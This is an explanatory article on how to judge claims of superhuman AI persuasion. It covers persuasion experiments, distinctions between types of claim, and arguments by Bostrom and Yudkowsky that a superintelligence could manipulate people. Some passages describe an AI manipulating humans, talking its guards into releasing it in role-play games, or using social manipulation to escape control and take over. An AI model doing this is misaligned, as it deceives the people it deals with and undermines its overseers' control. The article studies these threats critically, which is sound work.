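# Claims of superhuman persuasion and how to judge them

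## Persuasion, manipulation and how a change of mind is measured

Superhuman persuasion is the supposed ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) to change what people believe, want or do more effectively than any human can. Some writers on the future of AI use the phrase for a chatbot that raises more money per conversation than a professional fundraiser, while others mean a machine that could persuade the people guarding it to do almost anything.

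General intelligence is the ability to learn and reason well across many kinds of tasks. A chess program lacks it because it can only play chess. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far outperform the best human minds at nearly every kind of task. Present-day experiments use large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can hold a written conversation. ChatGPT is the best known.

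### Four kinds of influence

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communication, without force or payment. A woman who gets her brother to take the train instead of the plane by showing him the fares and journey times has persuaded him. He is the target, the person a persuader tries to influence. This definition covers both fair and unfair methods. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper led from the AI company Google DeepMind, also use the word broadly, but note that some scholars include threats and others include only rational argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion narrowly as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*,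 an article for the research group Forethought, uses a broader definition that includes relationship-building, capturing attention, inventing new religions and outright deception. A system could be very good at persuasion in Simon's sense and very bad at some of the other kinds Linch includes, so comparing two verdicts on "AI persuasion" requires first checking what each one covers.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, not by reasons they can inspect. A mother who wants her grown-up son home for the holidays, and makes him feel that he would be abandoning her when he plainly would not, is manipulating him. Philosophers have had a good deal of trouble turning such examples into a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, sorts most attempts into three families:

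- Manipulation bypasses reason. This fits influences that escape notice, but nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, and people call them manipulative all the same. If the definition widens to take in every non-rational influence, it catches graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.
- Manipulation is trickery, which leads the target into a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason. The guilty son fits well. The teenager who nags openly for a new phone does not.
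- Manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. This takes care of the teenager and misses the pure trick.

Joining the last two with an "or" covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter that reviews the same attempts to define manipulation, suggests that no definition may capture it. The dispute extends to ordinary medical practice. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than when the surgeon mentions a 10% death rate, and ethicists disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately picks the first wording is manipulating the patient.

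On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a belief that one knows or thinks is false. A seller who describes a car as accident-free, after paying for the repairs himself, deceives the buyer. Deception doesn't require a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of an academic who truthfully books a restaurant table as "Dr." so that the staff will think he is a physician and therefore wealthier. Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional, and that requirement is hard to apply to software because people dispute whether software has intentions. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a definition of AI deception that avoids this problem by defining it as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

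Coercion is control by force or threat. The standard example is the robber's "your money or your life". Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* uses it to distinguish threats, which propose to make a person worse off, from offers, which propose to make a person better off. Many theorists hold that only threats coerce. Others argue that offers can too when they leave no real choice, as when a rich man promises to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. Some scholars extend the term to strong social expectations or to nudges that work through shame. For claims about AI, the main point is that neither threats nor payment count as persuasion. A blackmailer uses words, but the victim complies because of the threat, and an AI that simply hired people would influence them without persuading them of anything.

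These categories are hard to separate in real conversations. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the line between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) address this by distinguishing harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They argue that manipulation is always harmful as a process because it subverts the target's own deliberation, while harm in the outcome depends on whether it succeeds and whether the change goes against the target's interests. They therefore count how often a model uses manipulative tactics and separately measure how much people change.

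### The standard experiment

Most recent studies of AI persuasion share one basic design. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, followed it in these steps:

1. Paid volunteers from an online panel rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. They answer three such questions, and the researchers take the mean.
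2. Software assigns each volunteer at random either to a persuader, human or AI, or to a chat with an AI about a neutral subject.
3. The two parties type to each other for two to ten turns, a turn being one message from the volunteer and one reply. The persuasive conversations took about 14 minutes at the median. Nobody tells the volunteers whether their partner is a human or a machine.
4. The volunteers rate their agreement again on the same questions.
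5. The researchers compare the mean final ratings of the groups. The gap between them, in percentage points (pp), is the persuasive effect.

The second group is needed because people's ratings drift when they answer the same question twice, and those who began at an extreme tend to move back towards the middle even if nobody tries to persuade them. Subtracting each person's first rating from the last in one group alone would mix this drift with the effect of persuasion. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, so the drift shows up in both and cancels out. To compare the groups, the researchers fit a statistical model that predicts the final rating from the first rating, the issue, the number of earlier conversations and the group. The first rating explains much of why people differ at the end, so including it makes the estimate of the group's effect more precise.

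The neutral chat is an active control, in which a comparison group has a similar conversation on an unrelated subject. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group talked to a chatbot about travel. This mattered because half of the study's topics concerned dealings between people and chatbots, and merely chatting with one might shift opinions on those. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control conversations were about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. An active control does not correct for what psychologists call demand characteristics, which are cues to the answer the experimenters hope for. Only the volunteers who have just heard ten minutes of argument for a policy get that cue.

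Other studies use different comparisons, so their figures are not interchangeable. Control participants in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) watched an unrelated video or, on one of the two issues, could be shown a blank page instead. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control participants information cards that favoured one side, so their effect is how much more a conversation persuades than one-sided reading does. The same chatbot would probably appear less persuasive in that test than in one where the control group chats about travel.

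### An invented example

Suppose a city is thinking of charging drivers to enter the centre, and 2,000 residents take part in an experiment, 1,000 in each group. Before the conversations, both groups average 40 out of 100. Afterwards, the group that talked to the persuasive AI averages 52 and the control group 42. The first group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument about the charge, so the effect is 52 − 42 = 10 percentage points.

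Another sample of 2,000 residents would give a slightly different number, and the confidence interval measures that uncertainty. If the final ratings in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread around the mean) of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/1000 + 25²/1000), or about 1.12. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 7.8 to 12.2 pp. If researchers ran the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average effect. With only 100 people per group, the interval would run from 3.1 to 16.9 pp. An interval that includes zero means that the data are compatible with no effect.

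A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, so a result with a very narrow interval can still be misleading if the question was badly worded or the volunteers were unrepresentative. The interval also describes the average change, so an interval from 7.8 to 12.2 does not mean that most people moved by between 8 and 12 points.

Preregistration guards against a different weakness, the selective reporting of chance results. A researcher with several outcomes, a dozen subgroups and some freedom over whom to exclude can nearly always find something that looks like an effect. Even when there is no real effect, one in twenty independent tests will, on average, pass the usual 5% threshold. Researchers preregister a study by recording the hypotheses, planned sample and analysis in a registry before collecting the data, so that others can compare the plan with the paper. Hackenburg, Wagner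 and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments, but not the follow-up survey that measured how much of the effects remained months later.

### What an average hides

A ten-point shift on an agreement scale measures the average change in agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Simon compares a shift of about that size to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer while still preferring white wine. This comparison assumes that everyone moves a little, which the average alone cannot confirm.

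For example, ten of the city's residents give first ratings of 0, 10, 20, 30, 35, 45, 55, 60, 70 and 75. Their mean is 40, and six of them oppose the charge, with ratings below the midpoint of 50. If we ignore the drift in the control group, their mean could reach 50 in any of these three ways.

| What happens | Move towards the charge | Move away from it | Opponents who end up above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
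| Everyone rises by 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| The resident at 0 goes to 100, the rest stay put | 1 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| Those at 20, 30 and 35 rise by 40; those at 70 and 75 fall by 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 of 6 |

All three count as an effect of 10 pp, but they have very different implications for the claim that an AI could talk "almost anyone" into something. In the first case, the persuader moves everybody a little, and the one convert was already at 45. In the second, one person in ten is completely converted and the other nine don't move. That is bad evidence for "almost anyone", though it might still worry somebody who fears that one convert in the right job is enough. The third includes a backlash among supporters that doesn't show in the mean.

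Real data do not show which pattern holds as clearly as the table suggests. An experiment can estimate the average effect because the control group's answers stand in for what the treated group would otherwise have said. But nobody can observe how the individual resident who rose by 40 points would have answered after a chat about recycling. Researchers can still report more than the mean. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also give the share of initial opponents who ended up in support. In their experiment on charitable giving, where each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus, they separate the rise in the number of donors from the rise in the size of gifts. A rise of one percentage point in that experiment is an average of one penny per person, which could come from everyone giving a penny more or from one extra person in a hundred giving the whole pound.

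Someone who starts at 95 on the scale can rise by only five points, so a group of near-supporters will look harder to persuade than it is. A rating also doesn't show whether someone will act on their view, so Akbulut and colleagues follow the second rating with two requests, one for a commitment in principle and one involving money. They call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and avoid calling it manipulative, because a rise from 40 to 50 looks the same whether sound evidence or flattery caused it.

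Readers of such measurements disagree about how much more people would change their minds if the persuader were far more capable than any yet tested. Some expect that a superintelligence could talk almost anyone into almost anything, or that AI will persuade better than any human before it matches humans in general ability. Others think people resist persuasion and respond to it unpredictably, and that the measured effects are small and fade.

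## Four different claims about superhuman persuasion

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "superhuman", which writers apply to very different abilities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, used the heading "Superpersuasion" for news that AI had beaten expert persuaders in typed conversations. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) uses a similar word for software that researches and argues full rounds of competitive debate. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used two different standards. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for spotting dangerous abilities in new models, reserved "superhuman" for a system that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. However, AI News reported that for one of its tests, OpenAI counted a model as superhuman if it ranked at or above the 95th percentile of human responses. A model could meet this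 second standard and still be unable to persuade people to act against their own interest.

Four claims are worth keeping apart:

- The comparative claim is that AI moves people more than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions.
- The control claim is that an AI could get almost any chosen person to do almost anything, even against that person's interests and after a warning.
- The sufficiency claim is that an AI would gain great power by persuading only some people, so it need not be able to persuade everyone.
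- The ordering claim is that superhuman persuasion arrives before superhuman general intelligence.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues test the comparative claim. The clearest official wording of the control claim is in the description of "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's 2023 plan. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has since moved persuasion out of that plan. The essay *Slightly super persuasion will do* defends the sufficiency claim with imagined cases in which an AI backs several ambitious people at once or wins over the head of an AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested the ordering claim in 2023.

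### Which claims imply which

Plausibly, no human can get almost anyone to do almost anything. If so, the control claim implies the comparative claim, because an AI with that ability would be far more persuasive than any human.

The comparative claim doesn't imply the control claim. Suppose the best human fraudster can talk one stranger in 1,000 into handing over their savings, and an AI can talk three in 1,000 into it. The AI is three times as good as the best human, but it still fails with the other 997. The real results show the same pattern, with much higher rates because the volunteers only had to change an opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of those who began on the opposing side ended up in support after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. The AI was clearly more persuasive, but about half of the opponents stayed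 unconvinced even though they had nothing to lose by agreeing.

The sufficiency claim has two parts. An AI must be able to persuade enough of the right people, and those people must be able to deliver great power before others stop them. The control claim, if true, would establish the first part but not the second. A much weaker ability might also be enough for the first part because of an AI's throughput, the amount of text it can produce in a given time. A human recruiter who wins over one person in 100 and has 1,000 conversations a year gains ten followers. An AI with the same success rate and a million conversations gains 10,000. The sufficiency claim could therefore be true even if the control claim were false and the AI were no better than a good human in any single conversation. It could also be false even if the comparative claim were true, since an AI that raises more money than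 any charity canvasser doesn't gain power by doing so.

The ordering claim is about when superhuman persuasion will arrive, so its truth depends on which ability the term refers to. If it means beating experts in short typed conversations, AI systems may already have it. If it means control, the ordering claim holds only if a system can control people before it surpasses them in general intelligence. Someone who thinks only a superintelligence could do this accepts the control claim but has to reject this version of the ordering claim.

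The comparative claim can also be true for one kind of act and false for another. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This denies the comparative claim only for harmful acts, so AI could still outperform humans at changing opinions or soliciting small gifts. If they are right, the control claim is false too, because trained humans can't control people either. But refuting their prediction wouldn't settle the control claim, since the AI fraudster with three victims in 1,000 would refute it without coming close to control.

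### What anyone making a claim has to state

An experiment described in *My brush with superhuman persuasion* shows how much the details matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns about superintelligence, had suggested a betting market that its owner would settle as "no" unless an AI talked the owner into "yes". The newsletter writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money, tried it with human persuaders to get a baseline. The writer promised to try very hard to settle on "no", ruled out violence and other crimes, and gave everyone a month. A couple of hundred traders joined. They offered cat pictures, threatened bad ratings and pledged donations, and one sent long appeals every day. The writer settled on "yes", despite having thought the chance of holding out was about 80%.

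The target was a named person who knew what was coming and meant to resist, which makes the test harder than most laboratory studies. But the act was trivial, and the writer was moved in good part by about $4,000 in donations to charity, which is closer to payment than to persuasion. One reader objected that the writer's price was low and that others would have held out. We need at least six details to know what such a result means for AI.

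Claims of superhuman persuasion differ first in their target, since "people" may mean average adults, people who are willing to listen, or one person named in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would not opt into conversations like those in their study may respond differently from the volunteers. Naming the target in advance matters because a persuader who is free to choose will pick the people who are easiest to persuade.

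The outcome of persuasion may be a stated opinion, a small gift, or a costly or harmful act. The Manifold writer notes that getting someone to reveal confidential information is much harder than getting them to scroll for a few more seconds, and much easier than getting them to betray their family. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that well-known tests of "dangerous" persuasion asked people only whether they believed something or would donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do without persuasion. People also hold some opinions more firmly than others. Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* concentrated on subjects such as ethical guidelines for space exploration because the company expected views on them to be less firm. Results on such topics may not apply to abortion or immigration.

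The channel, the time allowed and the permitted means also need to be specified. Fifteen minutes of typing is a different test from six months of daily phone calls. Even "the same conditions" needs to be defined. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the comparative claim held for debaters who had trained against the AI when each side wrote at its own pace. When the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its lead disappeared and the claim was no longer supported.

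A claim should also make clear whether the target is warned, can walk away and can consult others. The volunteers in the Oxford study could leave after two exchanges, but they didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The Manifold writer knew exactly what the traders wanted and also heard from those who had bet on "no". Each side pushed harder as the other did. Somebody who talks to a chatbot alone has no opposing side to hear from. The commentator Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* adds that a model at OpenAI's "Critical" level could presumably convince the people who talk to it that it is below that level, which is a good reason to keep whoever judges the test from talking to the model.

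The size of an AI's lead can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. In the Oxford study, AI moved opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen members of an online panel did, but by only 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The Manifold writer says that calling an AI superhuman for out-persuading bored undergraduates is like calling a chess program superhuman for beating people picked at random. Linch would reserve "genuinely superhuman" for systems that are meaningfully better than the very best people, such as top comedians and diplomats, in several important respects.

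Finally, the claim should give a success rate and say whether it is per conversation or per person. If each conversation has a 5% chance of success and the chances are independent, 60 conversations with the same person have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). In practice the chances are not independent, because someone who has refused twenty times is probably harder to persuade than most people. A low success rate per conversation therefore doesn't show that repeated attempts would give control over a person.

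### A loose sentence made testable

"AI will be able to hack human minds" leaves out all six details. The comparison with hacking suggests a method that works reliably and without the victim's consent, but someone could defend the sentence by pointing to a ten-point shift on a questionnaire. Here are three more specific rewrites, from weak to strong. Each is about the strongest AI available on an agreed date, because a failure by today's models can't refute a forecast about later ones.

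1. *The opinion statement.* In typed conversations of about 15 minutes, with each side writing at its own speed, an AI will shift paid volunteers' agreement with a policy by at least 2 pp more than expert human persuaders do. A large preregistered experiment would refute this if the 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead lay entirely below 2 pp.
2. *The money statement.* In a month of text messages, an AI will get at least 10% of randomly chosen adults to give £500 of their own money to a cause they opposed at the start, and the best human persuaders will get less than half as many. Everyone knows that the sender is trying to persuade them and may ask friends for advice. If only 20 people in 1,000 gave the money, the interval would run from about 1% to 3% and the statement would be false. It would also be false if the human persuaders did equally well.
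3. *The password statement.* A sceptic names 100 people who hold passwords to their employers' computer systems. Each promises beforehand not to reveal the password, hears exactly what the AI will attempt, and may consult anyone. Using text alone, without threats or payment, the AI gets at least 90 of them to reveal it within a month. Eleven people who hold out are enough to refute this.

The password statement must also require a minimum amount of reading, because otherwise a target could win by never opening the messages. The Manifold writer noticed the same loophole and chose not to use it. Even with this rule, the test covers only one harmful act, so an AI that passed would have met only part of the control claim, though a demanding part.

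The statement about opinions already has strong support. When the AI wrote at full speed, Hackenburg and colleagues found that it outperformed every human group they tested. Its smallest lead was 4.1 percentage points (interval 2.5 to 5.7), over the debaters who had trained against it. Their experiments don't test the other two statements, because no one could give away more than £1.

### Two errors of inference

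People on one side of the dispute treat a shift in average opinion as evidence of something close to control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, claims that events are already falsifying their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Its experimental evidence is a 2025 study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, used personal information about its opponents and was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But the people it persuaded only changed an opinion, which required no sacrifice, so the study doesn't test a prediction about acts against self-interest.

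The reply also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases are evidence that chatbots can contribute to harmful acts. They don't show how often this happens among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots each week, whether a trained human would have had less influence, or whether the same words would work on almost anyone.

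Opinion experiments are still some evidence about control. If AI had failed to move opinions at all, the control claim would be very hard to believe. But we would expect a ten-point shift both if control were possible and if AI persuasion levelled off slightly above a good canvasser's level, so the shift is little help in deciding which is true.

AI persuasion can do harm even though many people would refuse to ruin themselves whatever a chatbot wrote to them. If 40 of the 100 people in the password test had given in, the control claim would have failed badly, but no bank would want to rely on staff who gave in that often. When the success rate is much lower, the number of attempts matters more. A fraud that fools one person in 1,000 and reaches ten million people has 10,000 victims.

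Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this mistake. They argue that keeping AI under control becomes much more tractable if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded. This is reasonable, since guards do their job better if the AI can't persuade them not to. But they don't conclude that persuasive AI is safe in the hands of fraudsters or propagandists. In 2023, OpenAI saw a danger in models that were only as persuasive as typical human writing, and compared them to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for scams and political campaigns.

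*Risks from AI persuasion* likewise argues that persuasion poses risks somewhat distinct from the familiar story of an AI that seizes power. Zvi thinks persuasion would start causing trouble well short of control, because people usually see no reason to undo a belief once they hold it.

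## Reasons to expect a superintelligence to persuade almost anyone

The control claim predates chatbots that could argue. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world. One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control, win support and push people towards actions that suit its goals. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

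That standard is very high but comparative, so an AI could meet it without being able to control people. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university reconstruction of the book's central argument, states a stronger version of the premise, that a superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on earth, including humans, under its control. Because this version includes physical means, it could be true even if words alone were not enough.

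To conclude that an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, we need further premises. Different writers supply different ones, and together they make this argument:

1. Human minds are mechanisms, and mechanisms have flaws.
2. An AI with a better model of a person would find better ways to move that person.
3. People's preferences are inconsistent, and a persuader who sees the inconsistencies can exploit them.
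4. Exceptional human persuaders do far better than average ones, so there is room above the average and perhaps above the best.

### Minds as mechanisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The main thesis of their book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this outcome is easier to predict than the route to it. Someone who plays Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. By the same reasoning, our failure to imagine words that would persuade almost anyone is no evidence that such words don't exist.

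The comparison with chess assumes that the AI has enough means of persuading people. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum essay, points out that a far superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. An AI that can only send text may be similarly limited. A person can also stop reading, and the closest equivalent in chess is resigning, which loses the game.

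The premise about mechanisms is hard to dispute in itself. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that part of the mind is mystical and beyond explanation, and call intelligence a natural phenomenon like any other. *Levels of superpersuasion* goes further and argues that if your body is capable of an act, there must be some state of your brain in which you would perform it. An AI would then have to identify that state and bring it about through text or sound.

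The essay's best evidence that outside input can produce a chosen brain state comes from rats. Experimenters triggered and suppressed seizures by activating specific neurons, but they had to put light-sensitive proteins into the brain and shine light directly on it. A seizure is also much cruder than a purposeful act such as walking across a room and unlocking a door. The essay lists three obstacles to producing such an act: behaviour may be as chaotic as the weather, simulating a brain may take too much computing power, and a conversation may carry too little information in either direction.

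It also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could make him kill himself with ten words. He is probably right, but a persuader could have months rather than ten words. The premise that people are mechanisms shows only that every act has some physical cause, which doesn't mean that words can cause any act.

### A better model of the person

*What's so dangerous about AI anyway?* imagines a machine that watches a woman, Alice, for a couple of minutes and uses tiny movements of her face to make a good guess at what is bothering her. An AI could also read whatever its target has published online. A persuader who knows that Alice is worried about her mother's health, for example, can choose a subject she will care about and a moment when she will listen.

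But knowing a person well is not enough to persuade them. Couples who have been married for thirty years often can't get each other to stop smoking, however well they know each other. A superintelligence would presumably make better use of the same knowledge, though how much better is disputed. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts the general assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to us as a human does to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant and a mouse.

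A persuader doesn't have to predict everything in advance, so the comparison with the weather is weaker than it looks. A sailor can't forecast each gust but still reaches the harbour by correcting course. Similarly, an AI that reads every reply can drop an argument that annoys Alice and return to one that interested her. This helps only if she keeps replying and the AI has some way of influencing her strongly enough for the corrections to matter.

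### Inconsistent preferences

Economists and philosophers have long used a thought experiment called the money pump to show what is wrong with inconsistent preferences. Suppose Tom is choosing between phones. If two phones are within £50 in price, he picks the one with the better camera. Otherwise he picks the cheaper one. Phone A costs £300 and has a basic camera, B costs £340 and has a good one, and C costs £380 and has an excellent one. Tom therefore prefers B to A and C to B, but he also prefers A to C, because A is £80 cheaper.

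If the shop charges £1 for each change to an order, Tom will pay to go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. He will then be £3 poorer and have the order he started with. A real shopper would probably notice by the second time round. A cleverer seller who earns most on C would stop once Tom chose C. She would show him B next to A, then C next to B, but never C next to A. Tom would end up with a phone he would have rejected if he had compared it with A, and the seller would not have needed to lie to him.

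So a persuader can gain from seeing inconsistencies that the target doesn't see. Tom's rule lets the seller move him among three phones, but it gives her no way to get his bank password if he ranks keeping his savings above owning any of the phones. The argument supports the control claim only if almost everyone has a chain of steps, each of which they prefer to the last, leading from their present position to almost any act, which is a much stronger assumption than that people are inconsistent. Tom's inconsistency also means that a seller can't rely on him to stay persuaded, because the next seller only has to show him A beside C.

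### Exceptional persuaders

*Levels of superpersuasion* cites Steve Jobs, Hitler and Rasputin as examples of the most persuasive people in history. Some of their followers devoted their lives to causes they would not otherwise have chosen. The argument is that if a human can persuade people to do this, a more capable mind could persuade more people and succeed more often.

The essay then gives reasons to think that much of this success came from the situation. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian imperial couple because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and because the Tsarina was isolated at court. Other people saw what was happening and murdered him. Jobs was famous for bending other people's sense of reality, but this had little effect outside selling computers and phones. We also remember the few leaders who found a following and forget the many equally forceful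 people who didn't, so the famous cases make persuasive talent look more reliable than it is.

The evidence that AI can out-persuade trained humans is better for small acts. Clark reports that AI persuaded people to give 10.8 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* reports that people who play a confined AI in role-play games persuade their human guard to release them about half the time. This is weak evidence, because the guards were AI safety researchers unusually open to argument, and real prisoners seldom talk their way past real guards. Neither result shows how much more persuasive than the best humans an AI could be, which depends on the skill ceiling.

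### The comparison with hacking

People who find these premises convincing often say that an AI could "hack" a human. In computing, an exploit is an input or series of steps that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its designers didn't intend. Some badly written login pages, for example, paste whatever the visitor types into a database command. An attacker who types a fragment of a command in place of a name can get in without a password. The trick works every time, on every copy of the program, until somebody fixes the flaw. The attacker can also install a copy and practise on it in private.

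Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* quotes the whistleblower Christopher Wylie, who describes hacking a mind as identifying cognitive biases and exploiting them. A cognitive bias is a mental shortcut that tends to produce systematic errors. A surgeon who mentions the survival rate instead of the death rate relies on one, but many patients would decide the same way with either wording, so the bias makes a choice more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

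People's minds also work differently from one another. *Levels of superpersuasion* compares them to two computers that show the same picture on screen while one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack that works on the first will generally fail on the second. *Slightly super persuasion will do* treats cases of "AI psychosis" as clear evidence that existing AIs can hack humans. Those cases show at most that some people are very vulnerable, but an exploit would have to work on nearly everyone.

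A closer parallel is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. A network that recognises a photograph of an elephant may confidently label it a clock after changes a person would hardly notice. Attackers search for such changes, often with full access to the network's inner workings. If brains have similar weaknesses, there could be sentences that reliably produce a particular reaction that their meaning doesn't explain. Several research groups have looked for adversarial examples that work on humans.

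### An adversary trained to steer choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether a program could learn to steer people in simple games. In the first game, a player repeatedly chooses between two squares and sees after each choice whether it earned a reward. Before each choice, the program decides which squares would give a reward. It tries to make the player favour one square, the target, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole game. Because both squares have the same number of rewards, a player with no other reason to prefer one would choose each about half the time.

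The researchers built the adversary in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played a game of this kind without such an adversary. This network served as a simulated player.
2. They let a second program play against the simulated player and rewarded it each time the simulated player chose the target. Through trial and error it learned when to place the rewards.
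3. They set the trained program against 157 new people, whom they had recruited online. The simulated player followed each person's choices so that the adversary could adapt to them.

The new players chose the target 70% of the time. In further simulations, the adversary tended to place rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square and see them.

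The adversary had reached 76.4% against the simulated player, so about three quarters of its gain over the 50% baseline (20 of 26.4 points) carried over to real people. When Dezfouli and colleagues replaced the humans with a simple learning algorithm and trained the simulator on that algorithm's choices, almost all of the gain carried over (73.8% in simulation and 73.4% in the test). They suggest that the gap for humans may have arisen because the test participants came from a different population. They also report success in a game about holding back a response and in a social exchange game, where one version of the adversary steered players towards a fair outcome.

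The study shows that a machine can find a way to steer strangers without being told which bias to exploit. This still falls far short of the control claim. The players had no prior preference between left and right and nothing important to lose. The adversary sent no messages and only changed what happened when people acted, which is closer to rigging a slot machine than to persuading somebody. Even then, the players chose the square it was steering them away from three times in ten.

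Another game suggests that people can drop the habits an adversary would exploit. Earlier studies of rock-paper-scissors commonly found that players repeat a choice after winning and change it after losing. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, Sundvall and Dyson (2022) had people play against computer opponents. Participants played close to randomly when the opponent had no weakness to exploit, which would leave an adversary little to predict. They also learned to beat exploitable opponents, even when this meant going against those habits.

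### Images that mislead machines and people

Evidence from studies of vision is mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can anticipate how a machine will label images designed to fool it, including patterns that look like television static. This suggests that humans and machines use some of the same features. But people may be able to guess that a machine will label a pattern a penguin without seeing a penguin themselves.

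*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much overlap there is. It found that people and networks agreed only weakly, and that agreement varied a great deal between participants and images. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the experimenters controlled for the choice of images, the available answers and other details of the design, agreement fell almost to chance.

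Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle image changes of the kind that mislead neural networks also influence what people see. Together with the choice game, this result is a reason to take the idea of human adversarial examples seriously. However, a change in how someone sees a picture is very different from a decision to hand over money or a password, which a person can think about overnight or discuss with a friend.

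### Searching for the best message

A persuader doesn't need an exploit if it can try many messages and keep the best one. Suppose an AI writes N messages, tries each on a simulated version of its target and sends the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the true effects of these messages on the real person follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 pp. The expected gain over an average message is

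gain = ρ × σ × m(N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and ρ is the correlation between the simulated effects and the true ones. The term m(N) is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of N random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean, about 2.5 for 100 draws. The correlation matters because the winning message's high score comes partly from a real advantage and partly from errors in the simulator, and only the real advantage affects the person.

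| Messages tried | Gain with a perfect simulator | Gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 pp | 0.8 pp |
| 100 | 2.5 pp | 1.3 pp |
| 10,000 | 3.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 pp | 2.4 pp |

If an average message moves this person by 8 pp, the best of a million would move them by about 13 pp with a perfect simulator and a little over 10 pp with the weaker one. Searching a million messages instead of 100 takes 10,000 times as much work but less than doubles the gain, because values far out on a bell curve are rare.

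These figures depend heavily on the standard deviation. If it were 5 pp, every gain in the table would be five times as large, and the best of a million would add about 12 pp even with the weaker simulator. The effects may also not follow a bell curve. If one message in 100,000 had an enormous effect, a million attempts would include about ten such messages. The simulator would still have to predict their effect, which is doubtful if its training data were ordinary conversations that contained nothing similar.

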